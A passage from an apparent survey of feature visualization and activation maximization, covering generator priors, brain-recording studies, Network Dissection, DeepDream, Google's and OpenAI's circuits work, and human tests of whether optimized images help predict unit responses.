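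Another experiment tested whether the method was to blame for the layout of many class images, which showed no complete object, only dog fur or a bus at the edge of the frame. The group took five such classes, moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into five new classes, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes showed an entire school bus and a terrier standing on its feet, while those for the original five classes showed much the same partial views as before. In the original training set, only 2 percent of the school bus photographs and 4 percent of the terrier photographs showed the standard view, compared with 31 percent for table lamps and 49 percent for bramblings, a kind of finch. This is good evidence that the layout depends on what the unit learned, although these units, too, had to tell the two layouts apart.

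Networks that classify poorly gave a less clear result. The group trained one network on 10 percent of ImageNet and another on 25 percent. Their accuracies on validation photographs were 20.2 and 31.5 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for a network trained on the full set. The two weaker networks gave worse images, so the images partly reflect the quality of the network, but they were still recognizable. Either the weaker networks had learned much of what their classes look like despite their low accuracy, or the generator filled in some of what they had not learned.

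A captioning network, which describes images in sentences, provides a more convincing case. Nguyen and colleagues report in the survey that they used DGN-AM to search for images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees without birds, although the generator had trained on many bird photographs and might be expected to add a bird even if the captioning network didn't need one. The group then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network still described a bird, as the generated images had suggested it would. One example can't show how often this happens, but testing what the images suggest on real photographs avoids judging realism by eye.

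### Images shown to monkeys and people

Neuroscientists have tested the images on brains. Brain cells did not learn from ImageNet, and researchers can measure their responses while an animal or a person looks at an image.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) combined an image generator with recordings from awake macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. The generator, of the kind used in DGN-AM, had learned to turn activations from CaffeNet's sixth layer back into images. Researchers can't compute a gradient through a brain, so the group used a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one behind the 2014 fooling images. It combined and altered the generator's input codes whose images made a cell fire most.

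The evolved images made cells fire more than large numbers of natural images did. The more closely a new image resembled a cell's evolved image, the more it tended to excite the cell, so the evolved images captured something about the cells' responses in general. According to the 2019 survey, some of the evolved images resembled monkeys and the human staff the animals often saw. The survey also mentions a second team that used a PPGN and obtained images with eyes for cells already known to respond to faces.

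These results show that a generator can find effective stimuli, but not that every part of the image matters to the cell. A cell might respond strongly because of a single contour, while the rest of the image has little effect. The recent study *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives a reason for caution about naming the object in such an image. Most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images of unrelated things; in the study's example, a single cell might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that cells detect smaller features that recur in many objects. A generator trained on photographs might draw such a feature as part of a recognizable animal.

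The generator can at least draw more than recognizable objects. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study that used the same kind of generator with monkeys, points out that codes unlike those in its training can produce arbitrary patterns of contours, spots, colours and textures. This supports the reply to the objection, although the search may still be less likely to find such patterns than recognizable objects.

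Driving real cells does not require a generator either. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) worked with area V4, an intermediate stage of the macaque visual system. They used a layer of an artificial network to predict the activity at each recording site, then applied activation maximization to the prediction. The resulting images pushed activity at chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to raise activity at some sites without raising it at others, and reported unprecedented but imperfect independent control.

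Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended this approach to people in a brain scanner, again without a generator. They started with recordings of people watching two hours of film clips and ran the same clips through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. They then used linear regression to predict the response of each voxel, a block of brain tissue about three millimetres across, from activations in 21 layers of the network. The regression weights formed an extra layer whose outputs were the predicted voxel responses, and activation maximization could target one output or the average for a whole region. They used hand-written constraints, including random crops and small rotations, to make the images natural enough to interpret.

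The images for single voxels in face-responsive regions contained eyes and mouths, while those for scene-responsive regions contained buildings and streets. The method used no generator that could have added these features from its training, so they must come from the classifier, the regression weights and the simple constraints.

The two researchers then made images for five whole regions and showed them to people in the scanner. The table shows whether each region responded significantly more to its own images than to those made for the other four. In the last column, four people viewed images made from the averaged predictions for four other people.

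| Region and what it is known for | First person | Second person | Four new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, simple visual patterns | No | No | Yes |
| LO, objects | No | No | No |
| EBA, bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| FFA, faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RSC, scenes | Yes | No | No |

The face region gave the most consistent result. In each of the first two people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them, but many of the differences were too small to be significant. The images were also compared only with other synthesized images, so the result shows that they were selective, not that they excited a region more than ordinary photographs of faces or streets would. To measure what a generator adds, one could make images for the same region with and without a generator and compare the same viewers' responses.

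## How did the authors judge their images?

Researchers judged their images of units mostly by eye. When comparing their three methods in 2009, Erhan and colleagues wrote, "We do not have an objective measure". Le and colleagues measured their face unit's accuracy in 2012, but they also wrote that its top test images and optimized image "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces". In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues presented "what we believe are the most interpretable images for large convnets so far". A year later, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the images from their generator method "look almost real". They said there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", but argued that researchers should keep improving the images anyway. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), Hadji and Wildes still found that empirical studies of these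 networks had largely been limited to visualizations.

In practice, then, researchers judged their images by visual plausibility, or how recognizable or natural a picture looks to a person. This differs from faithfulness, which is how well a picture reflects what the network computes. The generator paper nearly equates the two when it calls its images the "most realistic-looking, and thus interpretable" so far. That inference needs an argument, because a picture can look realistic for reasons unrelated to the unit.

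### What a good-looking picture can show

If a search for an image that strongly activates a unit produces a clear picture of a dog, one might conclude that the search succeeded, that the image resembles the training data, or that the unit detects dogs.

Each conclusion needs different evidence. Comparing the unit's activation for the image with its activations for photographs shows whether the search succeeded. Many of the 2014 fooling images would do well on this comparison, although people could not recognize them. Judging whether the image resembles the training data requires only the image and some photographs, not the unit's response. Finding out whether the unit detects dogs requires predicting its responses to other images, such as photographs of dogs, bears and fur coats, and then measuring them. Only this last conclusion concerns faithfulness, because only it is about what the unit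 computes.

Researchers also judged by eye when choosing methods, settings and figures. Erhan's group used 100 filters in each linear combination because that number seemed best to them, and they called the choice subjective. Yosinski's and Nguyen's groups chose their settings by looking at the images.

Such choices favour images that resemble photographs. Suppose a unit responds to any kind of fur. One setting produces a patch of brown fur and another produces a whole dog, and both images activate the unit equally. A researcher who wants recognizable images will keep the setting that produced the dog. If the researcher then uses that setting for hundreds of units, the network will seem to rely on whole objects more than it does, and nothing in this procedure would reveal the mistake.

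The 2009 report describes a case in which the look of the filters and a numerical measure favored different machines. Restricted Boltzmann machines can learn the usual Gabor-like filters from natural images, but in the Montreal experiments, the machines that did so never had the lowest reconstruction error. Erhan and colleagues cautioned that this error is only a proxy for what the machines are trained to optimize.

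Nguyen's group found a similar gap in 2016. The units for the classes their network recognized least accurately still had "beautiful and recognizable" images. The group suggested that the network was confusing very similar classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If so, a good picture of sunglasses would suit either unit and not show why the network makes mistakes.

An unnatural result can reveal more about a network than a lifelike one. Nguyen and colleagues also synthesized 160-frame videos for a network that classifies human activities, and the transitions between frames were not smooth. When the group shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's classification hardly changed, so it depended little on frame order. A prior that favoured smooth transitions would have made the synthesized videos more plausible but hidden this property of the network.

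### What plausibility is worth

A recognizable object is evidence about a network if the search used no generator, as with the beetles Yosinski's group produced using only simple constraints. The evidence is stronger when several random starts produce the same object and the researcher shows every resulting image, because people who look through enough images can find an object such as a face in almost any texture.

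If the images for two units both look like television static, a reader cannot tell from them how the units differ or which photographs to try next. A recognizable picture at least suggests a hypothesis. During the training of one network, the images for the "swimming trunks" unit first showed people against a blue ocean, and showed the clothing only after about 300,000 updates. This suggests that the unit relied on the sea at first. One could test this by giving the network from before and after that point photographs of swimming trunks indoors, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report doing so.

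In their work on facets, Nguyen and colleagues found that some hidden units in the fully connected layers had no plausible picture. The images for these units always came out as hybrids, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. They printed these images and wrote that the evidence "reveals how little we know about the precise function" of such units. Showing only the recognizable images would have misled readers about these layers.

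### Do random mixtures of units look just as meaningful?

In their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues raised the more basic question of whether single units are the right thing to picture. Two of the co-authors, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had developed ways to picture them.

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for the image x. To study unit i, researchers commonly look for the images with the highest value of φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy's group replaced eᵢ with a list of random weights, v, and looked for the images with the highest φ(x)·v. Both lists define directions in the space of activations, and eᵢ is the direction that corresponds to a single unit.

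They compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, using MNIST test digits and, in AlexNet, ImageNet validation photographs. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. For example, one unit appeared to respond to a "lower round stroke" and one random direction to a "lower left loop". They concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. In their view, the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

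The paper's evidence is a few rows of images for each case. It does not report how many directions looked meaningful, or include judgments from viewers who did not know which rows came from units. Some captions offer alternatives, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which makes it easier to find a description that fits. The experiment used dataset examples, so it does not show whether optimized images for random directions would look equally good.

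Even if the rows look equally coherent, units may still be special. Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars, each with activations between 1 and 5. A mixture of the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 gives dogs scores between 0.8 and 4, and cars scores between 0.6 and 3. If at least nine dogs score above 3, the top nine images all show dogs, and the mixture looks like a dog detector. Cars appear only further down the ranking, so a short row of top images can't distinguish this mixture from the real dog unit.

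### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and compared each channel with 1,197 concepts as follows:

1. Record the channel's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5 percent exceed.
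2. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, add up the area that is both marked and labelled, and divide it by the total area that is marked, labelled or both.
4. If the highest score is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that concept.

A score of 0.04 requires little overlap. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 1,000, the two areas need to share only 77 pixels, since 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. The channel then counts as a detector even though about 92 percent of the area it marks shows something else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

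The score uses many more activations than a row of top images does. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the top 0.5 percent of a channel's 169 activations is almost one activation per image on average. If a mixture of the dog and car units marked both dogs and cars, its overlap with "dog" would fall.

To test the claim about random directions, the group took the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to classify 205 types of place. They multiplied its 256 channels, f(x), by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. If g is the rest of the network, reversing the rotation before the next layer gives g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so the rotated network classifies every image exactly as before.

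The rotated layer matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the original. If most directions were equally meaningful, it should have matched about as many. The group also tried smaller rotations, and the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased. This is strong evidence that units in this layer line up with human concepts far more often than random directions do. But some rotated channels still matched a concept, so the 2013 observation had some basis.

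The experiment also shows that a network's accuracy doesn't depend on whether its units are interpretable. In a second comparison, batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised the network's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that the technique lets a network rotate its channels more freely while it learns.

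They checked their automatic labels with online raters, who saw 15 images for each channel with the most active regions highlighted. In the fifth layer, the raters agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those channels, a second group of raters accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions, and raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82 and 37 percent. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few labels for simple patterns. A channel with a clear role can still score badly if the collection has no label for what it detects.

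Network Dissection comes closer to testing faithfulness than a viewer's impression does, because it measures responses to images that were not chosen to suit the unit. It can still assign the wrong concept. For example, a channel that responds to fur may overlap enough with regions labeled "dog" to count as a dog detector. The score also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the channel. Checking that requires removal tests like those in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

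Google's *Feature Visualization* reports that both earlier results broadly matched its authors' experience. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. The paper's examples included both optimized images and dataset examples, but according to the caption they were "hand-picked for interpretability". They therefore show that such directions exist, but not how common they are.

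Later researchers have often preferred directions to units for another reason. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that single units often respond to several unrelated things, while an analysis of many activations can often find a combination of units that represents one feature. Researchers look for these combinations deliberately, whereas the rotation experiment drew them at random, so the two findings do not conflict. A layer may also represent more features than it has units, and then no rotation could give every feature its own unit.

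### Choosing by eye in 2026

Some researchers still recommend choosing images by eye. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximization to a model that predicts brain-scan responses from the activations of a video network. They made images for seven brain regions without a generator, with five random starts per region.

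For a region known to respond to faces, Bladon and Bent's best-scoring image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph and −0.020 for random noise. But this image was not clearly the most face-like, and they called activation a "weak proxy for visual interpretability". They recommended choosing representative images "by inspection". In their main figure, they replaced one of the five images for the face region with the clearest face they had produced, and said so in the caption.

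This is reasonable for an illustration, but Bladon and Bent also use the images as evidence that the model has learned what each region responds to. If someone who knows that a region responds to faces picks the most face-like image, the face in it is no longer independent evidence. The selection does limited harm here because facial features appeared from all five starts.

They also measured each image's predicted effect on all seven regions, much as Erhan's group had fed each optimized image to every unit. The face image produced its largest predicted response in the face region. The image for V3, an early visual area, produced a larger predicted response in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179), which nobody could have seen by looking at the image.

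Bladon and Bent's choice of greyscale over colour shows how a plausible image can be mistaken for a faithful one. Their colour image for the face region scored 0.343, about the same as the greyscale one, but fine texture covered the face. They preferred the greyscale image and called its score a "more faithful measure of face-canonical drive". That may be right if the aim is to measure the model's response to faces. But if the texture raised the prediction, as they believe, the model also responds to texture, and the greyscale image leaves that out. Filtering the texture out of the colour image and measuring the prediction again would show how much the texture contributes.

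## How did these methods become feature visualization at Google and OpenAI?

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google brought activation maximization to programmers and artists with *Inceptionism* (2015). They started from noise and changed the image until a network classified it as a banana, much as the Oxford group had done. This worked poorly until they also required the image to share some statistics with natural ones, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms attached to the weights. They suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They could have tested whether the network needed the arm by giving it photographs of dumbbells on a rack, but they reported no such test.

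### From one unit to a whole layer

The post also describes a second procedure, which became known as DeepDream. The researcher chooses a photograph and a layer, but no unit, and the search strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike at each step. On 1 July, the three released their code with another post, *DeepDream* (2015), and asked people to share their results under the tag #deepdream.

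The code's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, gives the objective as the norm of all the activations in a layer. To maximize a single unit k, each step follows ∂aₖ/∂x. To maximize the norm, each step follows

Σᵢ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x

apart from its scale. Each unit's gradient therefore counts in proportion to the unit's current activation. Suppose a photograph of a cloud gives a bird unit an activation of 4 and a dog unit an activation of 1. If both units are linear, respond to unrelated patterns and have weights of norm 1, ten steps of size 0.1 raise the activations to about 10.4 and 2.6. The gap between them grows from 3 to 7.8. A search on the dog unit alone would have drawn a dog in the same cloud.

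A DeepDream picture thus depends on the photograph as well as the network. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Mordvintsev and his co-authors used the pictures to roughly gauge how abstract a layer's features are, since lower layers added strokes and higher layers added whole objects. When they repeatedly zoomed in and ran the procedure on its own output, the result no longer depended on the original photograph, and they could start from noise.

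The notebook lists three tricks for getting good images. One is jitter, which shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels. Another is dividing the gradient by its average size, so that each step changes pixel values by the same average amount, 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The third trick is to work at several sizes, or "octaves". The program shrinks the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time. It runs ten steps on the smallest version, then enlarges the detail it has added and transfers it to the next size up. The smallest version is about 2.7 times narrower than the original, so a unit's patch covers 2.7 times as much of the scene's width. The program can therefore draw large shapes first and add smaller ones later.

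### Filters from outside the universities

Others were writing their own programs at the same time. Audun Øygard's *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* came with pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), he applied the technique to single units in VGG-S, a network with five convolutional layers. He blurred the image between steps, as Yosinski's group had, but gradually reduced the blur so finer detail could form towards the end.

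Øygard also replaced the network's rectifiers with "leaky" ones, which let a small fraction of each negative value through. An ordinary rectifier has a gradient of zero when its input is negative, so a search that starts from a blank image may have no direction to follow. With leaky rectifiers, the search no longer runs on exactly the network under study, although Øygard reported no significant effect on the network's predictions.

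His pictures suggested that about 50 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer responded to features of dogs, and he found only one that clearly responded to cats. He couldn't interpret some pictures until he looked at the dataset examples, which showed that one channel responded to grids and another to out-of-focus backgrounds.

The technique worked less well on GoogLeNet, Google's deeper network. The centre of an image usually seemed to match what the unit detected, but the edges filled with unrelated detail. Øygard tentatively suggested, but didn't test, that this happens because each layer discards information about pose and position. The search has to fill in this information, and the details it adds at one layer may not fit those it adds at another, so more layers would mean more mismatches.

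Mike Tyka, who co-wrote "Inceptionism", tried a different filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), and credited Øygard and Kyle McDonald with the idea of using filters this way. A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour. An ordinary blur might turn the edge 0 0 1 1 into 0 0.25 0.75 1, while a bilateral filter leaves it almost unchanged. It removes faint noise, but because it preserves sharp contrasts, it may also leave strong fine stripes in place.

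Øygard and Mordvintsev also began to filter the gradient instead of the image. Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and Mordvintsev evened out the strength of its coarse and fine patterns in 2016. Google's main technical contribution to the field developed from this change.

### What the 2017 article added

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared these methods and applied their own combination to GoogLeNet. Google's announcement describes the work as building on DeepDream and "lots of work by others since". The table shows which parts were inherited and which were new.

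| Element | Where it came from | What the 2017 article added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Montreal (units), Oxford (class scores), DeepDream (layers) | A comparison of the options; most images maximize a channel |
| Penalty on fine patterns | Mahendran and Vedaldi, Yosinski and colleagues, Tyka | An explanation of blur as a penalty that depends on frequency |
| Random changes to the image | DeepDream's jitter | A combination of shifts, rotations and changes of size |
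| Decorrelated basis | Øygard's and Mordvintsev's filtered gradients | A new interpretation, and a version that also covers colour |
| Diversity term | Multifaceted feature visualization, artistic style transfer | Several images optimized together, without starting photographs |
| Learned priors | Nguyen and colleagues | A warning about what they can add |

The objective affects the layout of the picture. Maximizing a unit at one position fills only the patch of the image that the unit receives. Maximizing the whole channel rewards the pattern at every position, so the pattern tends to appear many times. This makes it harder to tell whether a channel responds to one eye or a pair of eyes, because eyes all over the image may reflect the objective.

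Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Stripes that repeat every two pixels turn into their own negative when shifted by one pixel, so the steps that strengthen them partly cancel out. A shape 40 pixels wide hardly changes under a one-pixel shift, so it can keep getting stronger.

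### A different basis for the search

Blurring the image after each step limits how strong a fine pattern can become, while blurring only the gradient slows the pattern's growth without limiting it. Suppose the gradient adds 1 to the pattern's strength at every step, and a blur keeps 29 percent of the pattern. If the blur acts on the image after each step, the strength levels off at 0.29/0.71, or about 0.41. If it acts only on the gradient, the strength grows by 0.29 per step and reaches 29 after 100 steps.

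Olah and his co-authors recognized the second method as preconditioning, a standard way to make an optimization problem easier by changing its coordinates. They used the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves, and scaled the waves so that coarse and fine ones would have equal energy in natural images. The search then adjusted the strengths of the scaled waves instead of the pixels.

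A step of size η in these strengths changes the image by ηJJᵀg, where J is the matrix that turns the strengths into pixels and g is the pixel gradient. A search through a generator changes the image in the same way, but here J is fixed and invertible, so every image remains reachable.

For example, an image of two pixels can be described by a coarse part, in which both pixels change together, and a fine part, in which they change in opposite directions. If the coarse part is typically ten times as strong in photographs, J multiplies it by 10. Because J appears twice in the expression, the coarse part of a step grows by a factor of 100, while the fine part keeps its size. Broad shapes therefore appear long before fine texture during the search.

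The article treats colour similarly. Red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together in photographs, so the article measures these correlations in the training set and uses coordinates that remove them.

In the article's comparison, images looked much better and developed faster in the new basis. The article leaves open whether the basis only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving with many more steps, which fits a difference in speed alone. But the new basis still seemed to reduce fine patterns when all other priors were switched off, which fits a change in the end point. If only the speed changes, the choice of when to stop acts as an unstated prior. The article's images come from 2,560 steps, and more steps might have brought back some of the fine texture.

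### Several pictures of one unit

The diversity term makes the search produce a set of images that differ from one another. To measure the difference, it uses a Gram matrix G for each image, which records how much each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where p runs over the positions. The search maximizes the usual objective plus

−Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

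where cos is the cosine of the angle between the matrices of images a and b, written out as lists of numbers.

G sums over positions, so moving a pattern doesn't count as a difference. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. If the first channel has an activation of 1 on the left in one image and on the right in another, both images have the same G, and the cosine is 1. If the second image activates the second channel instead, the cosine is 0. The term therefore rewards images with different features, such as textures or shapes.

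One channel's ordinary optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, so Olah and his co-authors concluded that the channel mainly detects fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with fur-like texture and colour. Another channel's diverse set showed various kinds of ball.

The same pressure can add features unrelated to the unit. In the article's example, eyes appear only because they make one image differ from the rest. The differences can also be unnatural, as when the images of balls failed to separate footballs from tennis balls. A method by Wei and colleagues may separate such types better. It clusters activations from training photographs and makes an image for each cluster, but it can find only types that occur in those photographs.

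### Why the article avoided learned priors

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale that runs from searching without a prior, which produces adversarial examples, to collecting examples from the dataset. Learned priors lie close to the dataset end. *Feature Visualization* warns that a very strong prior makes the search resemble looking through the dataset.

A viewer could then mistake something that merely appears alongside an object in photographs for something that excites the unit, as with the grass around the synthesized lawn mower. The article used weaker priors for its own images, which made them less realistic but also less likely to contain such misleading additions.

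Like the university groups, Google's researchers judged quality by eye, and they admitted that differences in settings made a fair comparison hard. But they published an appendix with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet, including those that made little sense. Readers could therefore check for selective reporting more easily than in the many earlier papers that showed hand-picked images.

### The tools and the people

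The experiments ran on code by Mordvintsev, some of which he had already published. He, Olah and Schubert turned it into Lucid, a library that other researchers could use. Google presented Lucid to a wider public through *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) and notebooks that ran in a web browser. Readers could reproduce an image just by opening a notebook and clicking a button.

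Olah and Schubert later worked at OpenAI, where their group studied GoogLeNet under its other name, InceptionV1. The OpenAI Microscope website showed optimized images and dataset examples for a unit within seconds. The group also used activation atlases, which are large maps of part of the space of features a network can represent, including combinations of units.

Dumitru Erhan, who had led the Montreal work, also co-authored *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced GoogLeNet. There is no sign that visualization influenced the network's design. Aaron Courville, Erhan's co-author on the Montreal report, commented on OpenAI's first essay about circuits.

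### What the images do in circuits research

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed explaining a network through circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. It was the first in a series of articles that *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) kept open to new contributors.

The weights between two channels in a convolutional layer form a small grid, often 5 by 5, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the two channels detect. If the optimized images show wheels for one channel, windows for another and cars for a third, a researcher can make sense of the weights between them. In one layer of InceptionV1, the car channel has positive weights for windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Researchers thus use the images to label the parts of a circuit, and a wrong label would lead them to misdescribe the algorithm.

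To show that a channel's label can be trusted, Olah and colleagues chose a family of channels that appear to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each channel detecting curves at a different angle. They gave seven arguments for this description.

| Evidence | What it checks | What would count against the curve description |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | What the search draws to excite the unit | Shapes other than curves |
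| Dataset examples | Photographs that activate the unit strongly or moderately | A second kind of content |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves, lines and corners | Strong responses to lines or corners |
| Joint tuning | Photographs rotated step by step | No handover from one detector to the next |
| Weights into the unit | How the unit computes its activation | Strong inputs from features unrelated to curves |
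| Weights out of the unit | Which later units use it | Uses that have nothing to do with curves |
| Hand-set weights | Whether the described algorithm works | A rebuilt detector that behaves differently |

Olah and colleagues say that the optimized image establishes a causal link, because everything in it "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". This is an advantage over a photograph, but the claim is slightly too strong, since the random shifts, the choice of basis and the number of steps also affect the picture. The image shows one input that excites the unit, but other inputs may excite it too.

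Dataset examples are the quickest way to find the other things a unit responds to. For one channel, 4e:55, the photographs and optimized images showed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such a channel polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic channels make circuits harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between those meanings.

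The last three kinds of evidence don't depend on the choice of images. Studying the weights could reveal an input that neither the search nor the photographs had found. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it as a small artificial network. A successful reconstruction shows that this algorithm is enough to detect curves. The original channel could still have rare responses that the algorithm doesn't account for, because it also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

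### Testing the picture of a curve

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, asked whether such extreme images represent a unit's ordinary behaviour. A unit might respond strongly to curves, as its picture suggests, but also respond weakly to something the picture doesn't show. One channel they studied in detail, 3b:379, was active in only 11 percent of cases, and most of those activations were weak.

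Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images without a curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves at the right angle, but many patches with weak activations had no curve that he could see.

How much this matters depends on whether one counts cases equally or weights them by activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 in 10 percent of cases and 500 in 0.5 percent. The weak cases are 20 times as common, but they contribute only 1 to the average activation, while the strong ones contribute 2.5. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the channel's activity.

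The remaining 45 percent is a large share for a supposedly pure curve detector. Cammarata and his co-authors attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. To support this, they calculated how much each unit in the layer below had contributed to the channel's response to a photograph, and synthesized an image from those contributions. The images revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But this check again relies partly on activation maximization, so if an early curve unit responded to something other than a curve in the photograph, the synthesized image would probably still contain a curve.

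The drawn examples are more independent. Some simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and the best ones matched the optimized image in angle and curvature. The channel also responded to drawn curves in many colours, which a viewer might not expect from the optimized images, where the colours on either side of the curve are bright and contrasting. It responded partly to corners when one of the two lines was correctly oriented, and more strongly as the corner became rounder.

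The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The optimized image shows what the channel responds to most, but it doesn't show this fragility.

The study also shows why a unit shouldn't be named too quickly. Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most were of clocks, so someone with only dataset examples might have called it a clock detector. The optimized image helped rule that out. In the next layer, dataset examples showed that a channel that looked like a curve detector was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

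Curves are also an easy case, because one might expect to find them and anyone can draw them. Channels that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other at first confused OpenAI's researchers, who came to see them as detectors for the boundaries of objects against blurred backgrounds. The optimized image for a dog head channel had an impossible geometry, but Olah and colleagues still found it informative and confirmed the label with photographs. Testing higher-level units with synthetic images takes much more work, such as building a 3D model of a dog's head.

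### Text models and sparse features

Language models don't allow the same kind of search. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed list, so there is no gradual path from "cat" to "dog". Gradient ascent can adjust the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result usually doesn't match any actual text. Passages from a dataset are already readable, so they are the natural choice for describing a feature in a text model, but they have the old problem that much of a passage may be irrelevant to the feature.

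Work on text models has also supplied a way to deal with polysemantic units. A sparse autoencoder learns to describe a layer's activations a through a longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given input. With a decoding matrix D, a common form of its training minimizes

‖a − Df‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

Zeiler and his co-authors had used the same two terms for their deconvolutional networks in 2010, to reconstruct images instead of activations.

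Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine InceptionV1 and its curve detectors. The autoencoder for the layer containing 3b:379 had eight times as many features as the layer had channels. At least some units that made no sense on their own helped represent interpretable features.

Activation maximization needs little change to picture such a feature. When the feature is active, its value is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, so the search follows the same weighted sum of their gradients. The brain studies by Shinkle and Lescroart in 2025 and by Bladon and Bent in 2026 also optimized images for learned combinations of a network's activations, but they learned the weights from brain recordings. In both uses, the picture depends on how well the weights were learned. If an autoencoder merges two features into one, a clear optimized image may show only one of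 them, so dataset examples are still as necessary as they were for single units.

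## Do the images help people predict what a unit does?

OpenAI's researchers relied on optimized images to label the parts of a circuit, although the people who developed the methods had judged such images mainly by how recognizable they looked. Starting in 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen tested whether the images help people predict how strongly a unit will respond to new photographs. Someone who understands what activates a unit should be able to make these predictions, and researchers can check them by running the photographs through the network.

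### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) described the first experiments of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine pictures that strongly excite a channel, and on the other, nine that push its activation as low as possible. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant has to pick the one that excites the channel more, and would be right half the time by guessing.

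The channels came from GoogLeNet. The explanatory pictures were either optimized images, made with the recipe from Google's 2017 article, or dataset examples from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with optimized images and 92 percent with dataset examples, and were close to chance without explanatory pictures. The group had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline and had not expected them to work better than the optimized images.

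Guessing alone gives 50 percent accuracy, so the two kinds of picture differ more than these figures suggest. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A participant with 82 percent accuracy then knows the answer in 64 percent of trials, and one with 92 percent accuracy knows it in 84 percent.

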